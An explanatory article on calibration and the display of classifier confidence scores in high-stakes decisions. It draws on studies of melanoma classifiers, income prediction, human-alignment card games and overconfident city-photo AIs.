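# Showing numeric model confidence beside predictions in high-stakes settings: false precision, anchoring and the display of alternatives

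## What a confidence score is and how it is shown

A confidence score is the probability a system gives that its prediction is correct. Decision-support systems often show this score beside the prediction to help the person deciding judge how far to rely on it. For example, a dermatologist might photograph a dark spot on a patient's back and run the image through a classifier, a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list of diagnoses. The screen then shows "melanoma, 84%".

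When a model labels a skin image "melanoma" with 84% confidence, the percentage describes a group of cases, because the spot itself either is a melanoma or is not. If the score is well calibrated, the label is right for 84 of every 100 images that receive that score. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) gives the usual reason for showing the score: in theory, people should rely on the system when the score is high and on their own judgement when it is low. This works only if the score is well calibrated and the reader understands that it describes a group of cases.

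### From raw outputs to a percentage

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. The last layer of the network produces one raw output (a "logit") for each label, and this can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the raw outputs into shares:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw output for label $k$, and $K$ is the number of labels. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to one. The system prints the label with the largest share, and that share is the confidence score.

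*Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis, 2026) describes a skin classifier with seven labels: melanoma, melanocytic naevus (an ordinary mole), benign keratosis, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesion. In an invented example, such a system produces raw outputs of 4 for melanoma, 2 for naevus, 1 for benign keratosis and −2.6 for each of the other four. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 84% for melanoma, 11% for naevus, 4% for benign keratosis and about 0.1% for each of the rest. The margin, which is the difference between the two highest probabilities, is about 73 percentage points.

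The list has no "none of these" option. The seven shares add up to 100% whatever the image shows, so psoriasis, or even a photograph that doesn't show skin, is still divided among the seven diagnoses, and one of them may come out high. Pathirana and colleagues trained on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin images that fall into exactly those seven classes, so the network had no examples from which to learn an eighth. Some systems drop softmax and give each disease its own yes-or-no probability. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, built chest X-ray models of this kind for two conditions, pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The two probabilities need not add up to one, and both can be close to zero, as they should be for a healthy chest, but neither shows whether the patient has some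 other disease.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that softmax outputs add up to one, as a probability distribution must, but don't necessarily match the real probabilities of the classes. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call these values "pseudoprobabilities", since normalising them doesn't tie them to how often the labels turn out right.

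Training itself can push a network's confidence scores above its actual accuracy, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. During training, the network incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, so the penalty is 0.17 if that probability was 84% and 0.01 if it was 99%. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty by raising the scores towards 100%. The scores are then also high on new images, including some that the network classifies wrongly. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

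### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a confidence score, Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the score. Of the cases with a score of 80%, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other score.

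Nobody can check this on one case, and hardly any two cases share exactly the same score. Evaluators therefore sort test cases into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share of correct predictions. Here is what that might look like for 1,000 invented cases:

| Average score in the group | Cases | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
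| 70% | 150 | 99 | 66% | 4 points |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 250 | 210 | 84% | 6 points |
| 98% | 300 | 282 | 94% | 4 points |

The model got 140 of the 200 cases scored at 80% right, while a calibrated model would have got about 160. A user who trusted the score would therefore expect 40 errors, but there were 60. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because chance would usually move the count by only about six either way. With 14 correct out of 20, chance would be a plausible explanation, which is why small test sets provide little evidence about calibration. The model is overconfident in every row of the table, with an average score of 84.4% when it is right 78.9% of the time.

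The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average of the groups' gaps, weighted by each group's share of all cases. For the table, it is 5.5 points. Before any correction, most of the networks Guo and colleagues tested had values between 4 and 10 points.

A low calibration error is useful, but it guarantees less than people tend to assume. A system that printed 79% beside every prediction would have an error of almost zero on these 1,000 cases, but nobody could use it to tell a safe prediction from a doubtful one. Because the error is an average, it can also hide a large gap in one group, such as the 10-point gap at 80%, and Guo and colleagues suggest also reporting the largest gap for high-risk uses. The measure also covers only the top label. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this "top-label"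 calibration from a stricter kind, in which every probability on the list has to match its frequency. The difference matters a good deal for a display that shows several probabilities, because a model could pass the usual test with its 84% for melanoma while the 11% for naevus beside it was badly off.

### Adjusting the scores

Developers can repair many miscalibrated scores without retraining the network. In temperature scaling, the simplest method, they divide all the raw outputs by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities fit best on a set of labelled cases kept out of training. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. In the example above, the melanoma score drops from 84% to 49% with $T = 2.5$ and rises to 92% with $T = 0.75$. Accuracy doesn't change, because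 dividing every output by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, with melanoma still first.

The same network can give the same image a confidence of 49%, 84% or 92%, depending on the temperature $T$. But temperature scaling works well on cases like those used to choose $T$. Guo and colleagues cut the calibration error of one network on a standard 100-class photo set from 16.5 to 1.3 points. Pathirana and colleagues reduced the error from 5.2 to 0.9 points on skin images, with a temperature of about 2.5. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) summarises work on cervical cell samples in which temperature scaling removed 85 to 95% of the error in every network tested.

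Correcting a confidence score does not always mean lowering it. Guo and colleagues made overconfidence the standard complaint about neural networks in 2017, but later results have been mixed. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that several of the newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that even newer networks were underconfident on everyday photographs, with scores lower than their rate of correct answers. When they adapted networks to four kinds of medical image, older convolutional designs and their modern descendants were better calibrated than transformers of any generation. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of cervical cell images, found all three of its networks underconfident. For two of them the best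 temperature was about 0.25, the lowest value the search allowed, so the true optimum may be lower. One therefore can't tell whether a neural network's 84% is too high or too low without measuring its calibration on the kind of image in question.

### Sound on average, wrong for this patient

Even a measured and corrected score is reliable only for the mix of cases on which it was measured. Suppose a model gives a score of 80% to 200 patients and is right for 160 of them, which is perfect calibration. If it is right for 129 of the 150 patients with light skin and 31 of the 50 with dark skin, the same 80% score corresponds to 86% accuracy in the first group and 62% in the second, but the overall check does not reveal this difference. Some methods aim to calibrate a model for many overlapping subgroups at once, but Hullman and colleagues judge that they need too much data to be practical once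 the list of labels is moderately long. Data are also scarce for rare diagnoses. The test set of Pathirana and colleagues held 2,014 images, of which only 22 were dermatofibromas, far too few to group by score.

Their melanoma results may show the problem in a real system. After temperature scaling, the overall calibration error was below one point, but the average score listed for melanoma was 84%, while only 72% of the images the classifier labelled melanoma were melanomas. The paper doesn't specify whether the 84% is an average over images labelled melanoma or images of actual melanomas. If it is the former, the system's melanoma predictions would be overconfident by about 12 points on average, and the low overall error would hide this.

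A temperature fitted at one hospital may not work at another, where the scanners, patients and labelling habits differ. Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained two networks on one large collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, fitted temperatures there, and then tested on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. The networks became worse at ranking diseased images above healthy ones, and for both networks and both conditions the adjustment raised the average confidence on wrong answers, for instance from 72% to 76%. This rise is weaker evidence than it seems, although they emphasise that it occurred in all four settings, because all four temperatures were below 1, and a temperature below 1 pushes every score away from 50%, including the scores of wrong answers. They had also fitted the temperatures on only 202 images. There is stronger evidence that the adjustment did not carry over in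 one network's calibration error for pleural effusion at the second site, which was 18.1 points both before and after the adjustment.

Larger comparisons had similar results. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration helped less as they distorted photographs more severely. At the heaviest distortion, temperature scaling left one network 3.4 points worse calibrated than no correction at all. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, and tested them under realistic changes of scanner, population or tissue stain. For single networks, adding a few unrelated pictures (here, photographs of textures) to the recalibration set protected calibration best, though it sometimes worsened calibration on ordinary cases. Averaging several networks also helped, as did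 starting from a network already trained on a very large image collection.

Calibration describes groups of familiar cases, so it does not show whether the score for a single out-of-distribution case is reliable. An out-of-distribution case is one unlike those the developers used to train and calibrate the model, such as an image of a condition missing from the label list. The screen may show 84% for that image in the same format it uses for a familiar case.

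### Four numbers that look alike

A user can also misread a sound number by mistaking it for a different kind of number. At least four kinds appear on these screens.

The number discussed so far is confidence in a label. It refers to the label shown on the screen, and it can be high whether that label is good or bad news.

Predicted risk is the probability of an event or a disease, whether or not it is the model's top prediction. Suppose the classifier gives naevus 60% and melanoma 30%. The screen shows "naevus, 60%", which sounds mildly reassuring, but the predicted risk of melanoma is 30%, which few doctors would ignore. Hullman and colleagues use a similar case, in which a doctor judging skin photographs remotely might send a patient straight to a specialist because of a moderate probability of a rare but deadly condition. When there are only two possible outcomes, confidence and predicted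 risk can add up to 100%. For example, a 10% risk of a heart attack within ten years is the same forecast as 90% confidence in "no heart attack", so a reader who confuses the two numbers can mistake a low risk for a high one.

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right, so it stays the same from one patient to the next. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a design guide from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), shows how similar overall accuracy and a confidence score can look. Its imaginary plant app can display "Poison oak (80%)" for one photograph, or a general notice that the app categorises images with 80% confidence on average. Only the first can help users decide about the plant in front of them. In the experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, the main model was 84% accurate at a two-way prediction, but its confidence score for any one person could be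 anywhere from 50%, equivalent to a coin toss, to nearly 100%.

An index on an arbitrary scale only ranks cases. A suspicion score of 8.4 out of 10 means that a case is more suspicious than one scored 7.9, not that it has an 84% chance of being cancer, and a case scored 8 need not be twice as likely to be malignant as one scored 4. Adding a percent sign doesn't turn an index into a probability. Google PAIR's mock-up of a running app, for example, describes a route as a "93% run match", and it is hard to say what would have to happen in 93 cases out of 100 for that figure to be correct.

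### Forms of display

Developers can present the same output in many ways. The table shows some of them for the invented melanoma case.

| Form | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Top-1 display without a score | Melanoma |
| Top-1 display with a score | Melanoma, 84% |
| Top-k display with scores (here k = 3) | Melanoma 84%, naevus 11%, benign keratosis 4% |
| Ranked alternatives without scores | Melanoma, naevus, benign keratosis |
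| Category | Melanoma (confidence: high) |
| Words | Probably melanoma |
| Frequency | Melanoma (correct about 8 times out of 10 on similar images) |

A display can also show confidence with graphics, such as bars or shaded ranges, or with a prediction set. A prediction set is a list of labels whose length varies from case to case so that it contains the true label at a chosen rate.

Each form leaves out some information. A top-1 display with a score doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided. "Naevus, 60%" looks the same whether melanoma accounts for 30% or the other 40% is spread thinly over six harmless conditions, though the two cases call for different actions. Categories depend on cut-off points that the developers pick, so 79% and 81% may fall into different categories, and the user never sees the cut-off. With words, readers have to guess the number. The frequency wording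 follows the experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, who rounded each score to a whole number out of ten because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

Research on how people respond to these displays distinguishes attitudes from behaviour. Overtrust is an attitude, the belief that a system is more reliable than it is. Overreliance is the behaviour of following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is that of rejecting it when it is right. Attitude and behaviour can differ, as when a tired doctor accepts an answer from a system he thinks little of. Some researchers call the two behaviours misuse and disuse. Older work on automation uses the related terms "automation bias", for excessive delegation to a machine, and "algorithm aversion", for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

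Anchoring occurs when a number a person has already seen pulls their own later estimate toward it. A pathologist who would have put the chance of cancer at 40% might settle on 55% after seeing 84% on the screen, without noticing anything new in the tissue. Experimenters often express this shift as the weight of advice, which is the size of the shift divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. In this example, it is about a third.

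False precision is stating a number more finely than the evidence supports. Google PAIR asks what a user should do differently when a system reports 87% confidence instead of 85.8%, and usually the answer is nothing. Often the evidence doesn't support the difference either. In the group of 200 cases above, 70% were correct, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anything from 64% to 76%. Estimating it to within one percentage point either way would take about 8,000 cases in that group, four times the number of images in Pathirana and colleagues' whole test set.

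## Income prediction with a well-calibrated score

A confidence score is most useful when it is well calibrated and the person deciding is about as good at the task as the model. If the model is far better or far worse, the person would do best to always follow it or always ignore it, and wouldn't need a score for each case. When the two are close, a calibrated score can show which predictions are safe to follow and which call for the person's own judgement. Displaying a high overall accuracy can't distinguish between these predictions, so if it makes people trust the model more, they will trust its wrong predictions more too.

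For an early test of this argument, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose a task on which people and the model would perform at similar levels. They asked 72 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles came from 1994 US census data and listed eight facts: age, sex, race, marital status, years of education, type of employer, occupation and weekly hours. Participants were unlikely to know much about the subject, so beside each fact they saw how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000 (5 for executives and managers, for example). They still had to combine the eight facts themselves.

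The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, which means that the researchers varied three things independently and ended up with eight conditions, each with 9 participants:

- The screen either showed the model's confidence score or left it out. The score appeared as a frequency: "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".
- The screen either showed the model's prediction or left it out. Participants who couldn't see the prediction had to decide blind whether to hand the case over to the model.
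- The model used either all eight facts or only seven. Participants with the seven-fact model knew that it lacked marital status, the most informative fact, and that they had it.

Each participant practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. For each profile, participants made their own prediction, saw whatever information their condition allowed, and chose between their own answer and the model's. They then learned whether they and the model had been right. Participants received a $3 fee, earned 5 cents for each correct final answer, and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

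Zhang and colleagues had checked that the scores closely matched actual outcomes. To include enough doubtful cases, they drew eight profiles from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. This lowered the full model's accuracy from 84% on ordinary test data to 75% in the experiment. A calibrated model should get about 75% on such a mix, because that is the average of the five bands' midpoints.

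### Reliance followed the score, but accuracy did not rise

The main measure was how often participants switched to the model's answer when it differed from their own. For participants who couldn't see the prediction, it was how often they handed the case over to the model.

Participants who saw no score switched about equally often at every level of model confidence, so they had not learned from practice and feedback to recognise the doubtful predictions. Participants who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80%. Between 60% and 80% the score made little difference, and below 60% they seemed to switch slightly less than people without it. There was strong evidence that the score's effect depended on the confidence level (p < 0.001), and weaker evidence that it increased switching overall (p = 0.035).

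The pattern was similar when participants had to hand over cases without seeing the model's prediction. They also did not rely less on the model that lacked marital status, which was reasonable because it was only one percentage point less accurate on the test data. But the experiment had so few people per condition that it could have missed moderate differences in either comparison.

With the score, people relied on the model more when it was more likely to be right, as supporters of such scores hope. But their final answers were not significantly more accurate than those of people who saw no score. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had expected people with the model's help to beat the model alone, at least on the low-confidence cases, but this did not happen.

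The payments give a rough idea of final accuracy. The average bonus across all conditions was $1.16, which corresponds to 28 correct answers out of 40, or 70%, if only the 40 test profiles counted. Participants could have earned about $1.30 by accepting all the model's predictions.

The experiment could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points, because it compared only 36 people with a score to 36 without, and a person's accuracy over 40 profiles varies by about seven points through luck alone. It is still fairly strong evidence against a large gain, at least for this task.

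In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with an explanation of each prediction, a bar chart showing how far each fact had moved the model towards a higher or a lower income. The bars nearly cancel out when the model's confidence is low, so people could have worked out the confidence from the chart. The nine new participants apparently didn't, because they switched about equally often at every confidence level, much like people who saw only the prediction. Their accuracy did not improve either. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people only checked whether the main reason was sensible. Marital status is a sensible reason to predict a higher income, but it can top the chart for a doubtful prediction as easily as for a safe one. The experiment tested only nine people and one style of chart, so it is weak evidence about explanations in general.

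### When people and models fail on the same cases

Zhang and colleagues argue that there was no gain because the profiles that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, although the gap was smaller in the low bands. So although a score of 55% correctly indicated that the model's prediction was unreliable, participants' own answers were no better. At high scores, participants mostly agreed with the model already, so their greater willingness to switch to its prediction changed few answers.

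In an invented example, a model judges 100 cases, giving 60 of them a score of 90% and the other 40 a score of 60%. Both scores are perfectly calibrated. Ana and Ben each get 70 of the 100 cases right on their own. Ana finds the model's low-scoring cases difficult too, while Ben knows something that helps him with those cases. Both use the score as intended, following the model when the score is 90% and their own judgement when it is 60%.

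| Correct answers | 60 cases scored 90% | 40 cases scored 60% | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Ana alone | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Ben alone | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Ana using the score | 54 | 22 | 76 |
| Ben using the score | 54 | 32 | 86 |

Ben gains 8 correct answers over the model alone. Ana loses 2, even though the score is just as well calibrated for her and she responds to it the same way. She would do better to follow the model every time, and then she wouldn't need the score. The average participant in the income experiment was in a position much like Ana's. Some participants also saw marital status, which was meant to move them closer to Ben's position, but one extra fact was apparently not enough.

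The same reasoning helps explain experiments that seem to give the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people tried to detect deception. Participants were 51% accurate on their own and the model was 87% accurate, so almost anything that made them accept more of the model's answers improved their results. They also accepted more of its wrong answers, which means the improvement did not come from knowing when to trust it. A study of confidence displays is therefore hard to interpret unless it reports how accurate people are without help, preferably at each level of the model's confidence.

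Even Ana could gain something in principle. She gets 22 of the 40 doubtful cases right and the model gets 24, but they may not be the same cases. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of the two would be right on about 33. To benefit, Ana would need a way to tell which answer is right when they disagree. The model's score can't help, because it is 60% on all 40 cases, but her own confidence might.

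### Matching the score to the person's own confidence

Calibration does not prevent another problem that can arise when a person combines two sources of confidence. *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) starts from a theoretical result the pair had reached two years earlier, about decisions with two options and an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Even if the model's probabilities are calibrated, someone who sensibly puts more trust in higher ones may never be able to make the best decisions.

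In an invented case, a doctor has to decide whether to give antibiotics to each of 200 patients, and treatment is right when a bacterial infection is more likely than not. For simplicity, a model's predicted risk of bacterial infection is always either 40% or 60%, and the doctor either suspects a bacterial infection or doesn't before seeing the number.

| Patients with a bacterial infection | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
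|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspicious | 35 of 50 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Doctor not suspicious | 5 of 50 (10%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 55% of the patients the doctor suspects of having an infection do have one, compared with 47% of the others. But the two signals combine badly. Perhaps a high fever raises both the doctor's suspicion and the model's score, and in this clinic it usually comes from a virus. When the doctor is suspicious and the model gives only 40%, the doctor has often noticed something in the examination that was missing from the model's data.

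The best policy is to treat suspicious cases at 40% but not at 60%, and other cases at 60% but not at 40%. It gives the right decision for 152 patients. Hardly anyone would come up with it, because a suspicious doctor would have to become less willing to treat as the model's probability rose. A doctor whose willingness to treat never falls as either signal rises can get at most 140 right, by treating everyone except patients for whom both signals are low.

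The problem disappears if the outcome never becomes less likely when both signals rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, call this perfect alignment. It can be written as

$$P(Y=1 \mid H=h,\, B=b) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid H=h',\, B=b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

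where $Y=1$ means that the outcome occurs, $H$ is the person's own confidence that it will, before seeing the model's number, and $B$ is the model's number. The best policy then has a simple form. For each level of their own confidence, people should act once the model's number passes a certain threshold. The largest violation of the inequality is the maximum alignment error, and the most that a sensible person can lose grows with it. In the table it is 43 points, the difference between 73% and 30% in the right-hand column.

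The word "alignment" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean that people and models err on the same cases, which makes a score less useful. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use it to mean a match between the two confidences and the outcome, which makes a score easier to use. A person and a model can be aligned in this second sense and still disagree often.

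Developers can improve alignment by calibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the suspicious doctor would then see 70% and 30% instead of 40% and 60%. However, the system has to ask for the doctor's opinion before it shows a number, and two doctors may see different numbers for the same patient. The developers also need records of doctors' confidence together with the true outcomes.

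### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea with an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. The game drew one card from the pile, and the player guessed its colour and rated their confidence that it was red from 0 to 100. The player then saw the "AI" probability of red and could revise both answers. Players gained a point, worth £0.12, for a correct final guess and lost a point for a wrong one.

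The AI's probabilities did not come from a trained model. The researchers used twelve values and made two kinds of pile for each, one with more red cards than the number implied and one with fewer by the same amount, so the number was right on average. They controlled alignment through the 21 cards that players saw. In one group, the draw favoured black cards four to one if the pile was redder than the AI number implied, and red cards if it was less red. So for any given AI number, players who felt surer of red were usually looking at piles with fewer red cards. A second group had the opposite bias, and a third saw a fair draw. A fourth group saw cards biased as in the first, but with AI numbers that the researchers had readjusted by multicalibration, using data from 302 additional players. Each of the four groups had about 100 people, and the study had 703 participants in all.

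The table gives the errors that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured in each group.

| Visible cards | Maximum alignment error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI number | 20 points | 3.6 points |
| Biased away from the AI number | 10 points | 9.0 points |
| Fair draw | 6 points | 5.5 points |
| Biased towards the AI number, numbers readjusted | 12 points | 3.3 points |

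The worst-aligned group had a lower calibration error than the two best-aligned groups, so someone choosing among the three by the usual calibration test would have picked the worst-aligned group.

The researchers counted a guess as correct if it matched the majority colour of the pile, whichever card came up. When players' first guesses were wrong, those in the two well-aligned groups ended with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. The statistical evidence for this difference was very strong. When the first guess was right, the well-aligned groups kept it one or two points less often, so better alignment perhaps also went with a few more spoiled answers.

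It is unclear how much of the 15 points comes from alignment itself. The groups also saw different cards, and the bias in the worst-aligned group pulled players towards the AI number. When players in that group were wrong, the AI was often wrong too and couldn't correct them, as happened with Ana. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that players and AI disagreed less in this group. They also calculated how well a sensible player could have done with the two confidences. This limit was barely lower in the worst-aligned group than in the others, so it can't explain much of the gap.

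The comparison using the readjusted numbers is cleaner because both groups saw cards drawn in the same way. The improvement was about 2 percentage points after both right and wrong first guesses. The evidence for it was strong after right guesses, but after wrong ones the odds that there was any improvement were only about 2.6 to 1. The researchers excluded 17 players from the original group and 9 from the readjusted one for unusual answers on attention checks, which could affect so small a difference. They expect larger gains from finer adjustment or more data, but they have not tested this.

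### Learning when to trust the score

Alignment might also help people learn from experience. Corvelo Benz and colleagues studied how much a person loses while learning the best policy, compared with someone who knew it from the start. If there are four levels of own confidence and ten model scores, a learner without alignment has to find the right action for each of the 40 combinations. Perfect alignment reduces this to finding four thresholds, one for each level of confidence.

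Without alignment, the expected total loss over $T$ decisions can be at least of the order of $\sqrt{|H| \cdot |B| \cdot T}$, where $|H|$ is the number of confidence levels and $|B|$ is the number of different scores the model can give. With perfect alignment, a suitable learning method keeps the loss to the order of $\sqrt{|H| \cdot T \log T}$, which does not depend on $|B|$.

They checked this by running learning algorithms on recorded human data, so the results don't show how quickly people would learn. The data came from the card game and from 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made on four other tasks. Algorithms that assumed the outcome becomes more likely as the score rises lost less than an algorithm without that assumption, even though alignment was never perfect. The one exception was a task in which people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000,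 as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. There, the outcome did not become steadily more common as the score rose. The score was a noisy average of human annotators' confidence, so the exception does not show whether the trained model in the 2020 experiment was aligned with its users.

The calculation also assumes that people find out the outcome after every decision, as the players and the income predictors did. A doctor who withholds a treatment may never learn whether it would have helped the patient. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment would speed up learning in that situation.

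## Photo recognition with a score set too high

The scores in the income experiment closely matched the model's accuracy, but many systems show scores that are too high. Users then have to notice the error and correct for it, and a single, moderately high score makes both hard. Suppose a program that recognises city photographs displays "Chicago, 80%" but is right only 70% of the time when it shows this score.

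### Why a single high score is easy to believe

The display shows only one answer. A user who thought the photo was of New York can't see the probability the model gave New York. A line such as "New York, 19%" might give them a reason to look at the buildings again. Without it, the only alternative to the displayed answer is the user's own first impression, which has no percentage attached and can easily seem weaker than it is.

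The display also doesn't show whether anyone has checked the score's calibration, and users are slow to discover poor calibration from experience. A single mistake would disprove a score of 100% but not one of 80%, because even a calibrated program would get one in five predictions wrong at that score. A user would have to learn the outcomes of more than 100 such predictions to tell with reasonable confidence whether the program's real accuracy was 70% or 80%.

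People can also easily read 80% as "yes", because they have to settle on one answer and 80% is well above half. Whether it is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who rounds 80% up to "yes" probably won't worry if the true figure is 70% either, although that means 30 mistakes in every 100 predictions instead of the 20 they expected.

Consider a user who is right 75% of the time and knows it. She sees a score of 80%, concludes that the program is better than she is, and follows it. The program is actually right 70% of the time, so she gets 70 of 100 photos right instead of 75. If the screen had shown 70%, she would have kept her own answers.

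Suppose a program is right 70% of the time but shows a score of 80%, and people follow it either always or never. The inflated score then harms only users whose own accuracy is between 70% and 80%, because they follow the program when they would do better on their own. A user who is right 65% of the time would gain 5 percentage points by following the program at either score, and one who is right 85% of the time would ignore it at either score. But most people decide case by case, and then an inflated score can also harm users who are less accurate than the program.

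### City photos with three levels of confidence

Li, Yang and Lee (2024) measured this harm in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. For each photo, participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice with a percentage and a coloured bar, and then made a final choice. The AI was a script with answers and scores fixed in advance. It was right 70% of the time, while people without help were right 65% of the time.

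Each of the two experiments had 126 participants in three groups of 42. The AI was 70% accurate in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average. Li and colleagues call the 70% version well calibrated because its average score equals its accuracy, which is a weaker condition than full calibration.

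Participants practised on 10 photos, answered a survey, and then judged 30 more photos without learning whether they were right. In the first experiment, they got no feedback during practice either. In the second, they first read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photo they learned whether their answer was right, and after the last one they also learned how accurate the AI had been.

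| Average score shown | Told about calibration? | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

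Overreliance here is the share of the AI's wrong answers to which participants switched, and underreliance is the share of its right answers to which they did not switch. The underreliance figures look high, but they apparently include photos on which the participant had already chosen the AI's city and so could not switch. Li and colleagues define these rates loosely, but the accuracy gains they report are consistent only with this reading.

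In the first experiment, the inflated score raised overreliance from 28% to 41% and reduced the gain in accuracy from 12 points to 7. The evidence that the gain shrank is fairly good, but with 42 people in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight points.

Of the 30 photos, the AI got 21 right and 9 wrong. With the calibrated score, the average participant switched to a right answer 5.7 times and to a wrong one 2.5 times. With the inflated score, the average was 5.6 right switches and 3.7 wrong ones. The extra 10 points of confidence led to about one more wrong switch and no more right ones. Perhaps few right switches were left to make, since people who are right 65% of the time would disagree with only about 7 of the AI's 21 right answers, and participants already switched on most of those with the calibrated score.

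The score that was too low did about as much harm, but in the opposite way. Participants who saw it switched to a right answer only 3.5 times and still switched to a wrong one 2.7 times.

If the participants were as accurate on their own as other people were on these photos, the calibrated group was right about 77% of the time, compared with the 70% they would have reached by always following the AI. They must have caught some of the AI's mistakes, which people in the income experiment mostly failed to do. One likely reason is that the researchers scripted the mistakes, so these didn't have to fall on photos that people also find hard. The inflated group was right only about 72% of the time, so the high score removed most of the benefit of their own judgement.

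### Few people noticed, and a warning did not help much

After the practice photos in the first experiment, only 11 of the 42 people shown the inflated score (26%) recognised that it was too high. Another 27 (64%) thought it was appropriate, and 4 thought it was too low. Most people in the other two groups also answered "appropriate" (67% with the score that was too low and 76% with the calibrated one), so most people seem to have chosen that answer whichever score they saw.

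Participants would have found it hard to do better, because they had seen 10 photos and could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Even with feedback, 7 right answers out of 10 would have been quite normal for a calibrated score of 80%.

In the first experiment, how much participants said they trusted the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, although the participants' behaviour did. A developer who tested the inflated display with only a trust questionnaire would probably have missed the problem.

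In the second experiment, which included the warning, overreliance among people with the inflated score was 32%, compared with 41% in the first. But underreliance was 80% instead of 73%. Participants wrongly switched their answer on about 0.9 fewer photos and rightly switched on about 1.5 fewer. Their gain in accuracy was about the same as without the warning, because some of the wrong switches they avoided would only have replaced one wrong answer with another. The gain remained more than 4 points below that of the calibrated group. Participants with the low score did not benefit from being told about it either.

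In both of these groups, people who knew the score was wrong also trusted the AI's predictions less than the calibrated group did, although the predictions were equally accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, so it seems arrogant when overconfident and incapable when underconfident.

The wording of the warning is a simpler explanation, at least for the inflated score. Its example of an overconfident AI was one that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the displayed 80% would have got 60%, which is below the average person's own accuracy, and would have had good reason to stop following the AI. Participants had also seen the AI's accuracy in practice, which should have limited this effect, but perhaps the vivid example influenced them more. A warning that gave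 the actual size of the error might have worked better, though the obvious remedy is to show 70% in the first place.

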